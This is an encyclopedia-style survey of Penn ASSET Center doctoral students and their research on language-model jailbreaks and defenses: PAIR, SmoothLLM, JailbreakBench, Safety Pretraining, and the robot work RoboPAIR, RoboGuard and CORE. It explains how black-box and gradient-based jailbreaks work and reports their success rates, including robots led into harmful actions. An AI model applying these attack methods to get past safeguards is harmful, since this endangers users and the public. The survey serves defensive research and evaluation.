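# Penn ASSET Center doctoral students and alumni in language-model security and robustness

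## The ASSET Center, its students and their early work on robustness

The ASSET Center (AI-enabled Systems: Safety, Explainability and Trustworthiness) is a research center in the University of Pennsylvania's engineering school. It opened in the summer of 2022 with Rajeev Alur, a professor of computer and information science, as director. Several doctoral students in faculty groups with ties to the center, including Alexander Robey, Anton Xue and Patrick Chao, did early research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse.

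In *About ASSET*, the ASSET Center planned to act as a "catalyst", using workshops and seed money to bring together existing groups in machine learning, programming languages, natural language processing, robotics and human-computer interaction, with medicine as the first area of application. By late 2023 it had more than 40 faculty and 50 students from various departments. Professors keep their own labs and add the ASSET affiliation, often alongside others. Osbert Bastani's home page, for instance, lists memberships in ASSET, two other Penn centers and a programming-languages club.

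Five faculty groups matter for the jailbreaking work, and their ties to the center vary in strength. Alur runs the center. Eric Wong, who joined the computer science department in fall 2022 and leads a group named Brachio Lab, says on his University of Pennsylvania page that he is part of ASSET. Hamed Hassani and George Pappas are in electrical and systems engineering and often advise students together. *Twelve ASSET Center Ph.D. Students Named 2026 AWS Fellows* (Melissa Pappas, 2026) lists one of their shared students among the center's twelve. Edgar Dobriban, a statistician at Wharton, Penn's business school, has the loosest connection. The clearest link is a news item on the center's website, *Edgar Dobriban Named 2023 Sloan Research Fellow*, which suggests a tie but doesn't establish membership.

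### Who counts as an ASSET student

Doctoral students enroll in a department and work for an adviser, so "ASSET student" is a somewhat fuzzy label. One way to define it is by funding. In 2023 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, gave $700,000 for ten doctoral students whose research Penn Engineering said took place "under the auspices of" the center. The ten included Robey and Xue but not Chao. For the next group of ten, faculty nominated students and a center committee chose among them with input from AWS, according to the ASSET Center's *Penn Engineering Ph.D. Students Receive Funding from Amazon to Advance Trustworthy AI*. A student could therefore work in an affiliated group for years without receiving this funding.

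The center's *ASSET Alumni* page is a less reliable guide. In August 2026 it listed Robey but not Chao or Xue. But it listed only three of the ten students from the 2023 gift (Robey, Stephen Mell and Yahan Yang), even though it included former postdocs and a former medical school professor. Chao's department doesn't explain his absence, since one of the alumni earned her doctorate in statistics and one of the 2026 fellows is a Wharton statistics student.

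Robey is an ASSET student by any of these measures. Xue is one because of his funding and advisers, regardless of what the alumni page lists. Chao's status is doubtful, and he is probably best described as a Penn statistics student who worked with ASSET faculty.

| Student | Department | Advisers | Doctorate | Tie to ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Robey | Electrical and Systems Engineering | Hamed Hassani, George Pappas | 2024 | AWS fellowship, 2023; on the alumni page |
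| Anton Xue | Computer and Information Science | Rajeev Alur, Eric Wong | Expected spring 2025, as of October 2024 | AWS grant, 2023 |
| Patrick Chao | Statistics (Wharton) | Edgar Dobriban | No year documented | Worked with Wong and Hassani |

The entries come from the students themselves. Robey dates his time at Penn from August 2018 to August 2024. In his CV, Xue (2024) lists the Amazon money as a grant to "the University of Pennsylvania ASSET fund". Chao calls himself a final-year student on his website but gives no date.

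### Jailbreaks and how researchers measure them

Companies train their chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as a request for instructions to build a bomb. People have found ways to word these requests, or add to them, so that the chatbot complies anyway, which is called a jailbreak.

Attacks differ in how much access they need. A black-box attack needs only a model's inputs and outputs, not its weights (the numbers the model learned in training). Anyone with an account on a commercial chatbot has that much access, so a black-box attack threatens even products whose makers keep the weights secret. An attacker who has the weights can calculate which changes to the input most increase the chance of a forbidden answer.

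Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test requests on which it gets the forbidden output, as scored by a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a list of telltale phrases or another language model, and the choice can greatly change the result. If a model answers 60 of an attacker's 100 requests but only 35 of the answers contain anything harmful, the success rate is 60% when the judge looks only for refusals and 35% when it checks the content. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the judge and the set of requests. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) complained in *JailbreakBench* that the field had no clear standard for such evaluations.

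Smoothing defends a model by running it on many randomly altered copies of an input and combining the answers, so that small changes to the input matter less. For a text prompt, the defender can make ten copies, swap a few random characters in each, and go with the majority of the ten responses. The model can still understand an ordinary question with a few typos, but some jailbreaks depend on an exact string of characters and stop working when a few of them change. Robey, Wong, Hassani and Pappas built a defense on this idea in 2023.

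Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps working correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. This problem and smoothing, a technique for addressing it, both predate chatbots. Before 2023, researchers mostly studied robustness in image classifiers, where an attacker can change the label the model assigns by altering pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Robey and Xue both worked on mathematical guarantees against such failures.

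### Lipschitz constants

One such guarantee uses a network's Lipschitz constant, the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. Formally, it is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x, y.$$

The bars measure distance. For the function $f(x) = 3x + 1$, the constant is 3, so changing the input by 0.1 changes the output by 0.3. If a network has a small constant, a small change in its input can't cause a large change in its output.

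For a classifier, a bound on $L$ gives a safety margin. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) proved in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* that the label cannot change if the image is altered by less than the gap between the network's top two scores divided by $\sqrt{2}\,L$. Suppose a network gives an image a score of 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", its second choice, and $L$ is at most 10. Then no change smaller than $2/(1.414 \times 10)$, or about 0.14, can alter the label. If the best available bound on $L$ were 40, the guarantee for the same image and network would be only 0.035, so the bound has to be tight to be of much use.

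Tight bounds on the Lipschitz constant are hard to compute. Virmaux and Scaman showed in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for networks with two layers, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. Multiplying together the largest stretching factor of each layer's weight matrix takes less computation and always gives a valid upper bound, but often a very loose one. For example, a small two-layer network can compute the absolute value of a number as $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$. Its true constant is 1, but each layer has a stretching factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so the product is 2. The bound is loose because the multiplication ignores the fact that the two hidden neurons are never active at once.

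The 2019 paper replaced the product with an optimization problem, LipSDP. (Robey was a doctoral student at the time, and the first author was Mahyar Fazlyab, also at Penn.) Its starting point is that common activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions that each neuron applies, have limited slopes. The slope between any two points on the function $\max(0,x)$, known as ReLU, lies between 0 and 1. One can write this limit as a quadratic inequality linking the change in a neuron's input to the change in its output. LipSDP gives each inequality a nonnegative weight, collects the weights in a matrix $T$, and looks for the smallest $\rho$ that satisfies

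$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho I & W_0^\top T \\ T W_0 & -2T + W_1^\top W_1 \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0.$$

This is the version for one hidden layer with ReLU, where $W_0$ and $W_1$ are the weight matrices. $\preceq 0$ means that multiplying the matrix on both sides by any vector never gives a positive number. When the vector is the change in the input followed by the change in the hidden neurons, the result is the squared change in the output, minus $\rho$ times the squared change in the input, plus a term that the slope limits keep at or above zero. If this total is never positive, the output can't change by more than $\sqrt{\rho}$ times the change in the input, so $\sqrt{\rho}$ is a valid bound on $L$. In the absolute-value network, setting $T$ to the identity matrix and $\rho$ to 1 satisfies the condition, so the method gives the true answer of 1.

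Problems of this type are semidefinite programs, which standard software can solve, though slowly when the matrix is large. Fazlyab and colleagues offered three versions that require different amounts of computation. LipSDP-Layer uses one weight per layer, LipSDP-Neuron uses one per neuron, and LipSDP-Network adds a weight for every pair of neurons. On a network with a single hidden layer of 3,000 neurons, the Neuron version took 735 seconds and the Layer version took 473. The largest test had 50,000 hidden neurons in 500 layers, which the researchers split into five-layer pieces. The Neuron version took about 12 minutes and the Layer version about 4. On networks trained to read handwritten digits, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than the two rival methods that could handle more than two hidden layers. The researchers also found that networks trained to resist attacks had lower Lipschitz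 bounds, and that accuracy fell as they strengthened that training.

LipSDP-Network, the version that had seemed most accurate, turned out to be wrong. In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) built a network with two hidden neurons that closely imitates a cosine curve, so its Lipschitz constant is about 1. They showed that LipSDP-Network would accept any positive bound for it, however close to zero. The error was in the constraints on pairs of neurons, because two neurons with the same activation function can be at different points on its curve. With ReLU, one neuron's input can rise from −1.5 to 0 without changing its output, while another's rises from 0 to 1 and its output rises by 1. The pairwise constraint wrongly rules out this case, in which the first neuron's input changes more but its output changes less. The Neuron and Layer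 versions have no such constraints and remain valid, as does the comparison with rival methods on handwritten digits. The 2019 suggestion that LipSDP-Network nearly reached the true constant no longer holds, because its results are not guaranteed to be upper bounds.

Xue and Robey worked together on reducing the computation LipSDP requires. In a layered network each layer feeds only the next one, so most entries in LipSDP's matrix are zero, and the nonzero ones form overlapping blocks along the diagonal. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) proved that this pattern is "chordal", a property from graph theory that lets one replace a condition on the whole matrix with separate conditions on the blocks. The replacement is exact, so the two methods return identical bounds. For the largest network in their tests, with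 50 layers and 50 neurons in each hidden layer, the basic version of their method replaces one matrix of 2,452 rows with 49 blocks of at most 100 rows each.

They timed the method on 50 small networks with random weights. It was clearly faster than LipSDP on networks deeper than about 20 layers, but not necessarily on those with 10 or fewer, where setting up the many small blocks can take as much time as it saves. It also used more memory. The method has a parameter that adds constraints between nearby neurons, and raising it appeared to tighten the bound at least tenfold. But Pauli and colleagues had disproved those constraints, and Xue and colleagues later added a note that in general only the lowest setting certifies the constant. The speed result holds at that setting, though they did not test any trained networks.

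Newer methods have since replaced those in both papers for computing these bounds. *ECLipsE* (Xu, 2024) splits the calculation into small subproblems, and the faster of its two algorithms solves each with a formula instead of a semidefinite program. On deeper networks, it cut computing time by a factor of up to several thousand, with bounds close to or better than the best earlier ones. Lipschitz bounds also do not carry over easily to chatbots, because they assume numerical inputs, where a "small change" has a definite size, and a jailbreak can be a complete rewrite of the original request.

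Robey worked on other robustness projects before he turned to language models. In the 2023 funding announcement, Penn Engineering described his research as deep learning that withstands natural changes in lighting, background and weather. He had also written with Dobriban and Hassani on the tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification, a year before the three worked with Chao and Wong on jailbreaks. Chao's early work was in statistics. In one result, he and his coauthors showed that the sample mean remains an optimal estimate of a population's average when the data have drifted from that population in a certain bounded way, although the common advice in such cases is to use a sturdier estimate such as the median.

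## Jailbreaking research at Penn, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an attack that uses a model's weights to search for a string of characters, usually gibberish, that makes the model comply when appended to a forbidden request. In October, the Penn group posted SmoothLLM, a defense against GCG, with Robey as first author. A week later, the group posted PAIR, a black-box attack that needs no gibberish, with Chao as first author. Xue's first work on jailbreaks was a later theory paper, Logicbreaks.

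### PAIR

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, used one language model to search for jailbreaks of another. The attacking model proposes a prompt and the target answers it. If a judge does not classify the answer as a jailbreak, the attacking model receives the answer and proposes another prompt. The method needs only black-box access and produces readable prompts. The team tested seven models on 100 harmful requests, with at most 90 queries per request.

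| Target model | Attack success rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | none |

The "twenty queries" in the title fits Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, better than it fits Gemini or the GPT models. The averages also leave out the requests on which PAIR failed. PAIR still used far fewer queries than GCG, which used about 256,000 per request and succeeded on 56% of requests to Vicuna and 2% of those to Llama-2. GCG also can't run directly on a model whose weights are secret, such as GPT-4, which PAIR jailbroke about half the time. Robey, the second author, included PAIR in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), and later adapted it to robots.

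### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) based *SmoothLLM* on the fragility of GCG's strings. Randomly changing 10% of a string's characters could push the attack's success rate below 1%. A defender doesn't know whether or where a prompt contains such a string, so SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt. It makes $N$ copies and changes a percentage $q$ of the characters in each, by replacing characters with random ones, inserting extra ones or overwriting one continuous patch.

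The model then answers every copy, and a function JB gives each answer a 1 if it counts as a jailbreak and a 0 if it doesn't. If $Q_j$ is the $j$-th copy, the vote is

$$V = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{JB}(\mathrm{LLM}(Q_j)) > \frac{1}{2} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

SmoothLLM returns a randomly chosen answer from the majority group, so if most of the answers are jailbroken, the user gets a jailbroken one. A simple version of JB only checks for refusal phrases, so a 1 means only that the model didn't refuse. Most copies of an ordinary question also get a 1, and the user should receive a normal answer. With this kind of JB, SmoothLLM is meant to recover the refusal that the model would have given without the attack, and doesn't independently judge what is harmful.

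The guarantee rests on an assumption called $k$-instability: the attack fails if at least $k$ characters of the added string change, and works otherwise. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one altered copy defeats the attack. Since SmoothLLM alters the copies independently, the probability that the defense works is

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

Suppose each altered copy has a probability $\alpha = 0.8$ of defeating the attack, and there are 7 copies. The defense works if at least 4 of them defeat it. The probabilities that exactly 4, 5, 6 or 7 do so are 0.115, 0.275, 0.367 and 0.210, which add up to about 0.967. Voting therefore cuts the failure rate from 20% with a single altered copy to about 3%.

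However, voting only helps if $\alpha$ is above one half. If each copy defeats the attack with probability 0.4, a majority of 7 copies defeats it only 29% of the time, which is worse than using one copy.

The defender can raise $\alpha$ by changing more characters. Robey and colleagues' attacks on Llama-2 averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the added string. If changing five characters of that string is enough to break it, their formula gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 when the defender swaps 5% of the prompt (8 characters) and about 0.99 at 10% (16 characters).

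In the SmoothLLM experiments, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on undefended Vicuna and 51% on Llama-2. When SmoothLLM used character swaps and more than six copies of the prompt, both rates fell below 1%. With 10% of the characters swapped and only two copies, which require one extra query, the rates fell to about 14% and 3%. The researchers also designed a version of GCG to attack SmoothLLM, and it did no better than the ordinary one. But they had to optimize it against a stand-in for the defense, because GCG relies on gradients, which can't be computed through random character changes, so a better attack may exist.

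The defense needs $N$ queries for each one an undefended model needs. Robey and colleagues pointed out that this is tiny compared with the 256,000 queries GCG uses to produce one attack string. I don't think this comparison is very informative, because an attacker can produce a string once and reuse it, while the defender runs the extra queries on every request, including harmless ones.

Typos in the prompts also make the models' answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Vicuna's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77.4% to 71.9%, and Llama-2's fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

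### Jailbreaks in ordinary prose

The $k$-instability assumption is reasonable for gibberish, where the exact characters matter, but it fails for a jailbreak that works through its meaning, such as a harmful request inside an invented story. A model can follow a story with a few typos, so $\alpha$ may be well below one half, and changing enough characters to raise $\alpha$ would also ruin ordinary questions. Robey and colleagues saw this difference in their own tests, where SmoothLLM nearly eliminated GCG's success but only halved PAIR's on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it did much better against PAIR on GPT-3.5.

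In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues tested SmoothLLM again, using 10 copies of each prompt with 10% of the characters swapped. Each table cell shows the attack success rate without the defense, then with it.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% → 4% | 3% → 0% | 47% → 0% | 4% → 4% |
| PAIR | 69% → 55% | 0% → 0% | 71% → 5% | 34% → 19% |
| Popular handwritten template | 90% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
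| Handwritten template plus random search | 89% → 68% | 90% → 0% | 93% → 4% | 78% → 56% |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the SmoothLLM paper, which reported near-zero success for the same random-search attack. Part of the difference may come from how the benchmark's version of SmoothLLM labeled answers for its vote. It used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, which missed 61% of the jailbreaks in the benchmark's own check of judges. However, this was an easy test for a defense, because the attackers reused prompts they had found against the undefended models and did not try to get around SmoothLLM.

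*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) replaced the typos with rewording. Robey shared first authorship with Jiabao Ji and Bairu Hou of the University of California, Santa Barbara. The model rewrites each copy in one of seven ways, such as correcting the spelling, summarizing, paraphrasing or translating it into French. The vote then works as before. Summarizing can remove the story around a harmful request, leaving a plain request that the model refuses. Correcting the spelling does little to fluent prose but breaks up gibberish. A small trained network chooses the type of rewording for each prompt.

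PAIR prompts developed against undefended Vicuna succeeded 46% of the time against the character-swapping version of SmoothLLM and 20% of the time against semantic smoothing. Semantic smoothing also preserved more of Vicuna's answer quality. The model scored 46.8% on an instruction-following test with no defense, 44.2% with semantic smoothing and 18.7% with SmoothLLM.

But when the researchers ran PAIR directly against a model defended by semantic smoothing, the attack still succeeded on 34% of requests, compared with 48% against SmoothLLM and 76% with no defense. These figures come from only 50 requests. Semantic smoothing also takes more computation per copy, because the model has to rewrite each one before answering it.

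When Vicuna paraphrased GCG prompts, it often turned the gibberish into a readable instruction, for example about the format of the answer. Ji and colleagues showed participants one answer and two paraphrased prompts, and participants picked the prompt that produced the answer 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. These results offer a clue to why the gibberish works, since GCG's strings may have more in common with prose jailbreaks than they appear to.

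### JailbreakBench

By early 2024 it was hard to tell which attacks and defenses were best. Researchers used different requests and judges, and counted queries in different ways. Many didn't release their jailbreak prompts or code, and companies kept changing the commercial models, so others couldn't repeat the tests. GCG's success rate on Llama-2 was 51% in the SmoothLLM paper and 3% in JailbreakBench. Chao and colleagues attributed GCG's lower scores mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge.

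Chao and Robey were two of the benchmark's four equal first authors, with Edoardo Debenedetti of ETH Zurich and Maksym Andriushchenko of EPFL. The benchmark has 100 harmful requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. About half are new and the rest come from earlier collections. Each harmful request has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, to detect models that refuse too much. Llama-2 looked very robust to PAIR but also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests.

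To choose a judge, the team compared six candidates with the majority view of three human experts on 300 examples. Checking for a list of refusal phrases, the method from the original GCG paper, matched the experts' view 56% of the time and wrongly flagged 64% of the harmless examples. Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, matched it 90.7% of the time and GPT-4 90.3%. The team chose Llama-3-70B because anyone can run the same version of it indefinitely.

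PAIR's scores show how much the choice of judge can matter. The final version of the PAIR paper and JailbreakBench used the same 100 requests, the same versions of four target models and the same attacking model. Yet PAIR's success rate on Vicuna was 88% in the PAIR paper and 69% in JailbreakBench. The corresponding rates were 48% and 34% on GPT-4, and 51% and 71% on GPT-3.5. The main stated difference is the judge. In the PAIR paper, Llama Guard's output determined both when the attack could stop and whether it had succeeded. With up to 90 tries per request, even occasional false positives can produce many false successes. JailbreakBench avoids this by barring attacks and defenses from using its judge.

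The benchmark also stores the jailbreak prompts and the models' responses, so others can check the scores or test a new defense on the same attacks. Other researchers had hesitated to publish such prompts because people could misuse them. Chao and colleagues argued that most of the attack code was already public, that search engines could find most of the information, and that developers could use the stored prompts to train models to resist them. They shared the prompts with leading AI companies before publication. A public leaderboard tracks the results, and Google's Gemini 1.5 team was among the benchmark's early users.

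### The safe-harbor proposal

Jailbreaking research involves sending commercial chatbots requests that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others prohibited. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Longpre, Kapoor and 21 co-authors, including Robey and Chao, asked AI companies to protect independent researchers who do this work in good faith.

The proposal asked companies for two commitments. They would promise not to sue researchers, under US anti-hacking law or otherwise, for work that followed the company's rules for reporting flaws. They would also make all reasonable efforts not to penalize those researchers' accounts, with an appeals process for mistakes. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details private for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and avoid harming users. The proposal's most important condition was that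 companies should not be the sole judges of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were at the time.

It's hard to tell how often companies punished researchers. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withheld most details to protect the people involved. They also described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. Their evidence came from people who had done such research, so it is little help in estimating how many others the rules deterred.

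OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing legal protections to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the exact scope remained unclear. Cohere allowed adversarial testing but made no explicit legal promise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a summary by some of the same authors. More than 350 people signed an accompanying open letter. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found no major developer with comprehensive protections.

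Others have since taken up the idea of a safe harbor. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), whose platform connects companies with outside security researchers, launched a voluntary safe harbor for AI testing. Companies that join promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still recommended safe harbors that month, and noted that companies could offer much of the protection by contract, without new laws.

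### How newer models compare

The success rates from 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. In June and July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested newer models from four companies for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They combined 67 known techniques into 1,500 jailbreaks, 1,000 at random and 500 with guidance from an experienced red-teamer. They tried these on requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. A jailbreak counted as "universal" if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas.

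Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an estimated $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $278 each. Of the expert's 500 attempts, 385 worked on Grok and 231 worked on Gemini. Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) put the cost of finding one at about $14,000 or more.

These results are not directly comparable with PAIR's, because PAIR needed only one success per request and could write a new prompt each time, whereas a universal jailbreak has to work on most requests in an area. Timm and colleagues also excluded attacks that adapt to the target's answers, such as PAIR. They expect such attacks to be especially effective against the most robust models, so the clean results for Claude and GPT show resistance only to fixed attacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk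 given after work on GPT-5, an earlier model, Davies reported that his team had broken every frontier model it tested, though with much more effort than before.

Timm and colleagues mainly advise developers to use several layers of guardrails, such as separate filters on inputs and outputs and monitoring of the model's reasoning. Their five headline recommendations do not include smoothing. Guardrails of this kind work best when the developer runs the model, as with all the models on the leaderboard, because people who download an open-weight model can leave them out. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), which includes open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek families, found that most models rarely gave harmful answers to direct requests, but that some became much less safe under jailbreak attacks.

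## Alexander Robey at Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan AI, 2024 to 2026

Robey finished his doctorate in August 2024. The next month, he became a postdoc at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) under J. Zico Kolter, who helped develop GCG, and a research consultant at Gray Swan AI, a company that sells security for AI systems. According to his October 2025 CV, both jobs were due to end in May 2026.

It's unclear where he works now. In February 2026, Robey's own website still listed him at CMU and Gray Swan. In April, Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) described him as a "former" CMU postdoc. The ASSET Center alumni page still listed him at CMU in August, but it is probably out of date, since the planned end date had passed by then. Neither Penn page names a new employer.

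Gray Swan offers companies custom research and protection for their AI systems, and it has run public competitions in which people try to break AI agents. It has close ties to Kolter's group. Fredrikson was Robey's contact at the company, and he, Kolter and Andy Zou, three of GCG's authors, appear repeatedly in the list of papers on Gray Swan's *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field*. The list goes back to 2018 and includes a lot of university research, so it's better evidence of who works with Gray Swan than of what the company has produced. It also shows an older link to Penn through Eric Wong, who worked with Robey on PAIR and SmoothLLM and wrote three of the listed papers with Kolter between 2018 and 2020.

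Robey and his collaborators gave a tutorial on jailbreaking language models and agents at ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference. That year he also spoke at Microsoft Research in January and gave a talk on model misuse at OpenAI in August. His guest lectures at universities include one for a course on AI and criminal justice.

### Safety Pretraining

SmoothLLM protects a model after its developer has finished training it. At CMU, Robey joined a project that started at the other end, with the text a model first learns from. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, cited GCG and PAIR as evidence that teaching a finished model to refuse changes it only superficially. Robey was the fourth author, and the team included Kolter and Zou, who gave both CMU and Gray Swan as affiliations. (One version of the paper also lists Robey under DatologyAI, a data company. His CV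 has no such job, so this may be a mistake.)

Language models learn first from a huge amount of web text, which is called pretraining, and only later from examples of how to answer questions and when to refuse. The researchers scored web text for harmfulness from 0 (safe) to 5 and changed it in four ways:

- A language model rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 to add context and explain the dangers.
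- For text with scores of 4 or 5, a model wrote conversations in which an assistant refuses a related request and gives its reasons.
- A model turned those conversations into educational articles about why the behavior is wrong.
- The researchers scattered a special warning tag through harmful passages, so that the model would learn to associate the tag with such content.

The tag is also useful after training. As the model generates text, a search procedure keeps several possible continuations and checks how likely the tag is to come next in each. It discards the half where the tag is most likely and picks from the rest in the usual way.

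The comparison used models with 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The researchers gave each pretrained model conventional safety training, then fine-tuned it on grade-school math problems. Even harmless-looking fine-tuning like this tends to weaken a model's refusals. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests from existing benchmarks, including JailbreakBench. Each row from the third onward adds to the one before.

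| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after math fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of risky text | 33.6% |
| With refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| With educational articles | 20.0% |
| With warning tags (the full method) | 8.4% |

Removing all the risky text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The timing of the tags also mattered, and the success rate was about 30% when the researchers used them only in the later safety training. All the models had rates near zero before the math fine-tuning, so a developer who tested them only then would have missed these differences.

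However, the "attack" here is mostly a plain harmful request to a model that has lost some of its safety training. The main experiments didn't include attacks such as PAIR. The researchers are also inconsistent about whether unnecessary refusals increased. Their introduction mentions a modest increase, but they found none when they tried 300 harmless requests on sensitive topics.

Robey also worked on antidistillation sampling, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025. The method changes how a model selects its words so that its answers remain useful to readers but are less effective as training data for copying the model.

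### RoboPAIR and RoboGuard

After leaving Penn, Robey worked with researchers there mainly on robots. He collaborated with Pappas, Hassani, the engineering dean Vijay Kumar, and Zachary Ravichandran, a doctoral student in Penn's GRASP robotics lab. Ravichandran was second author on their first robot paper and led the work on the two defenses that followed.

That first paper introduced RoboPAIR, a version of PAIR for robots that use a language model to plan their actions. Wojcik (2024) reported in *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots* that RoboPAIR had a 100% success rate on three systems: the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot; the Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled research vehicle; and Dolphin, a language model that drives a simulated car. ChatGPT controlled the two physical robots. The 100% covers only the harmful tasks the team chose for these systems,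 so it isn't an estimate for robots in general. The researchers told the companies about the flaws before publishing in October 2024. The ASSET Center funded part of the work.

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, responded with RoboGuard, a guardrail that checks a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. It works as follows:

1. Before the robot starts, its designer writes general rules in plain English, such as "do not harm humans", and lists the actions the robot can take.
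2. As the robot moves, it builds a map of the places it can go and the people and objects near each one.
3. A second language model reads the rules, the actions and the map, and works out what each rule requires in that setting. It writes the result as formulas in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. This model never sees the user's prompt, so a jailbreak in the prompt can't reach it directly.
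4. An ordinary program translates the robot's plan into the same language and checks it one action at a time. If the plan satisfies every formula, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard substitutes behavior that does.

Suppose a person is standing in region 2. From "do not harm humans", the second model might derive

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{goto(region 2)},$$

which means that the robot must never go to region 2. If a jailbroken planner proposes going to region 1 and then region 2, the program accepts the first action but rejects the plan when it reaches the second. If the person isn't on the map yet, RoboGuard has no such formula and lets the robot explore. In a test on a real robot, it added the restriction once the robot had found the person.

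The last step is pure logic, and Ravichandran and colleagues proved that its output satisfies the formulas whatever the planner proposes. But a language model writes the formulas, and RoboGuard's failures in the tests came from formulas that were missing or inadequate. Some scenarios, for example, required the model to recognize that a hammer can be a weapon. The method also needs an accurate map.

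In simulation, the team tested seven kinds of harmful behavior, each worded ten ways, in three environments. RoboGuard cut RoboPAIR's success rate from 92.3% to 2.3%. On a real Jackal given 35 harmful requests, the rate fell from 100% to 0%. An attacker who could see the map and the formulas and adapt to them succeeded 5.2% of the time in simulation. In the office-building simulations, the success rate was 4.3% when the second model reasoned step by step before writing the formulas and 12.8% when it didn't.

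RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks, but there were only ten. A guardrail that blocked one safe task in five would still have about an 11% chance of letting all ten through.

### CORE

RoboGuard needs rules from its designer and a map from the robot. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (February 2026), Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues presented CORE, which works out specific safety rules from the robot's camera images. Robey was the third author.

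A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, names safe and unsafe areas of the camera image in a fixed format. For a wet-floor sign, it might mark the floor as safe but the area around the sign as unsafe. For a row of traffic cones, it can mark the gaps between them as unsafe, even though the robot would fit through. Other software finds these areas in the image and uses depth measurements to place them on a grid of the floor. Each grid square counts as safe if at least half of the observations of it were safe.

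CORE then has to keep the robot inside the safe squares. It uses a control barrier function, a tool from control theory that Robey had worked on at Penn in 2020. Here the function $h$ is the robot's distance from the edge of the safe area, and it is negative outside that area. CORE changes the robot's intended movement as little as possible while requiring

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -0.25\,h.$$

At 2 meters from the edge, the robot can approach it at no more than 0.5 meters per second. At 0.4 meters, the limit is 0.1 meters per second, and at the edge it is zero.

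The team ran 60 simulated trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area, half with safe tasks and half with unsafe ones. CORE correctly allowed or stopped 95.0% of the tasks overall and stopped 93.3% of the unsafe ones. A version that chose its rules before observing the environment stopped only 16.6% of the unsafe tasks, and ordinary obstacle avoidance stopped none.

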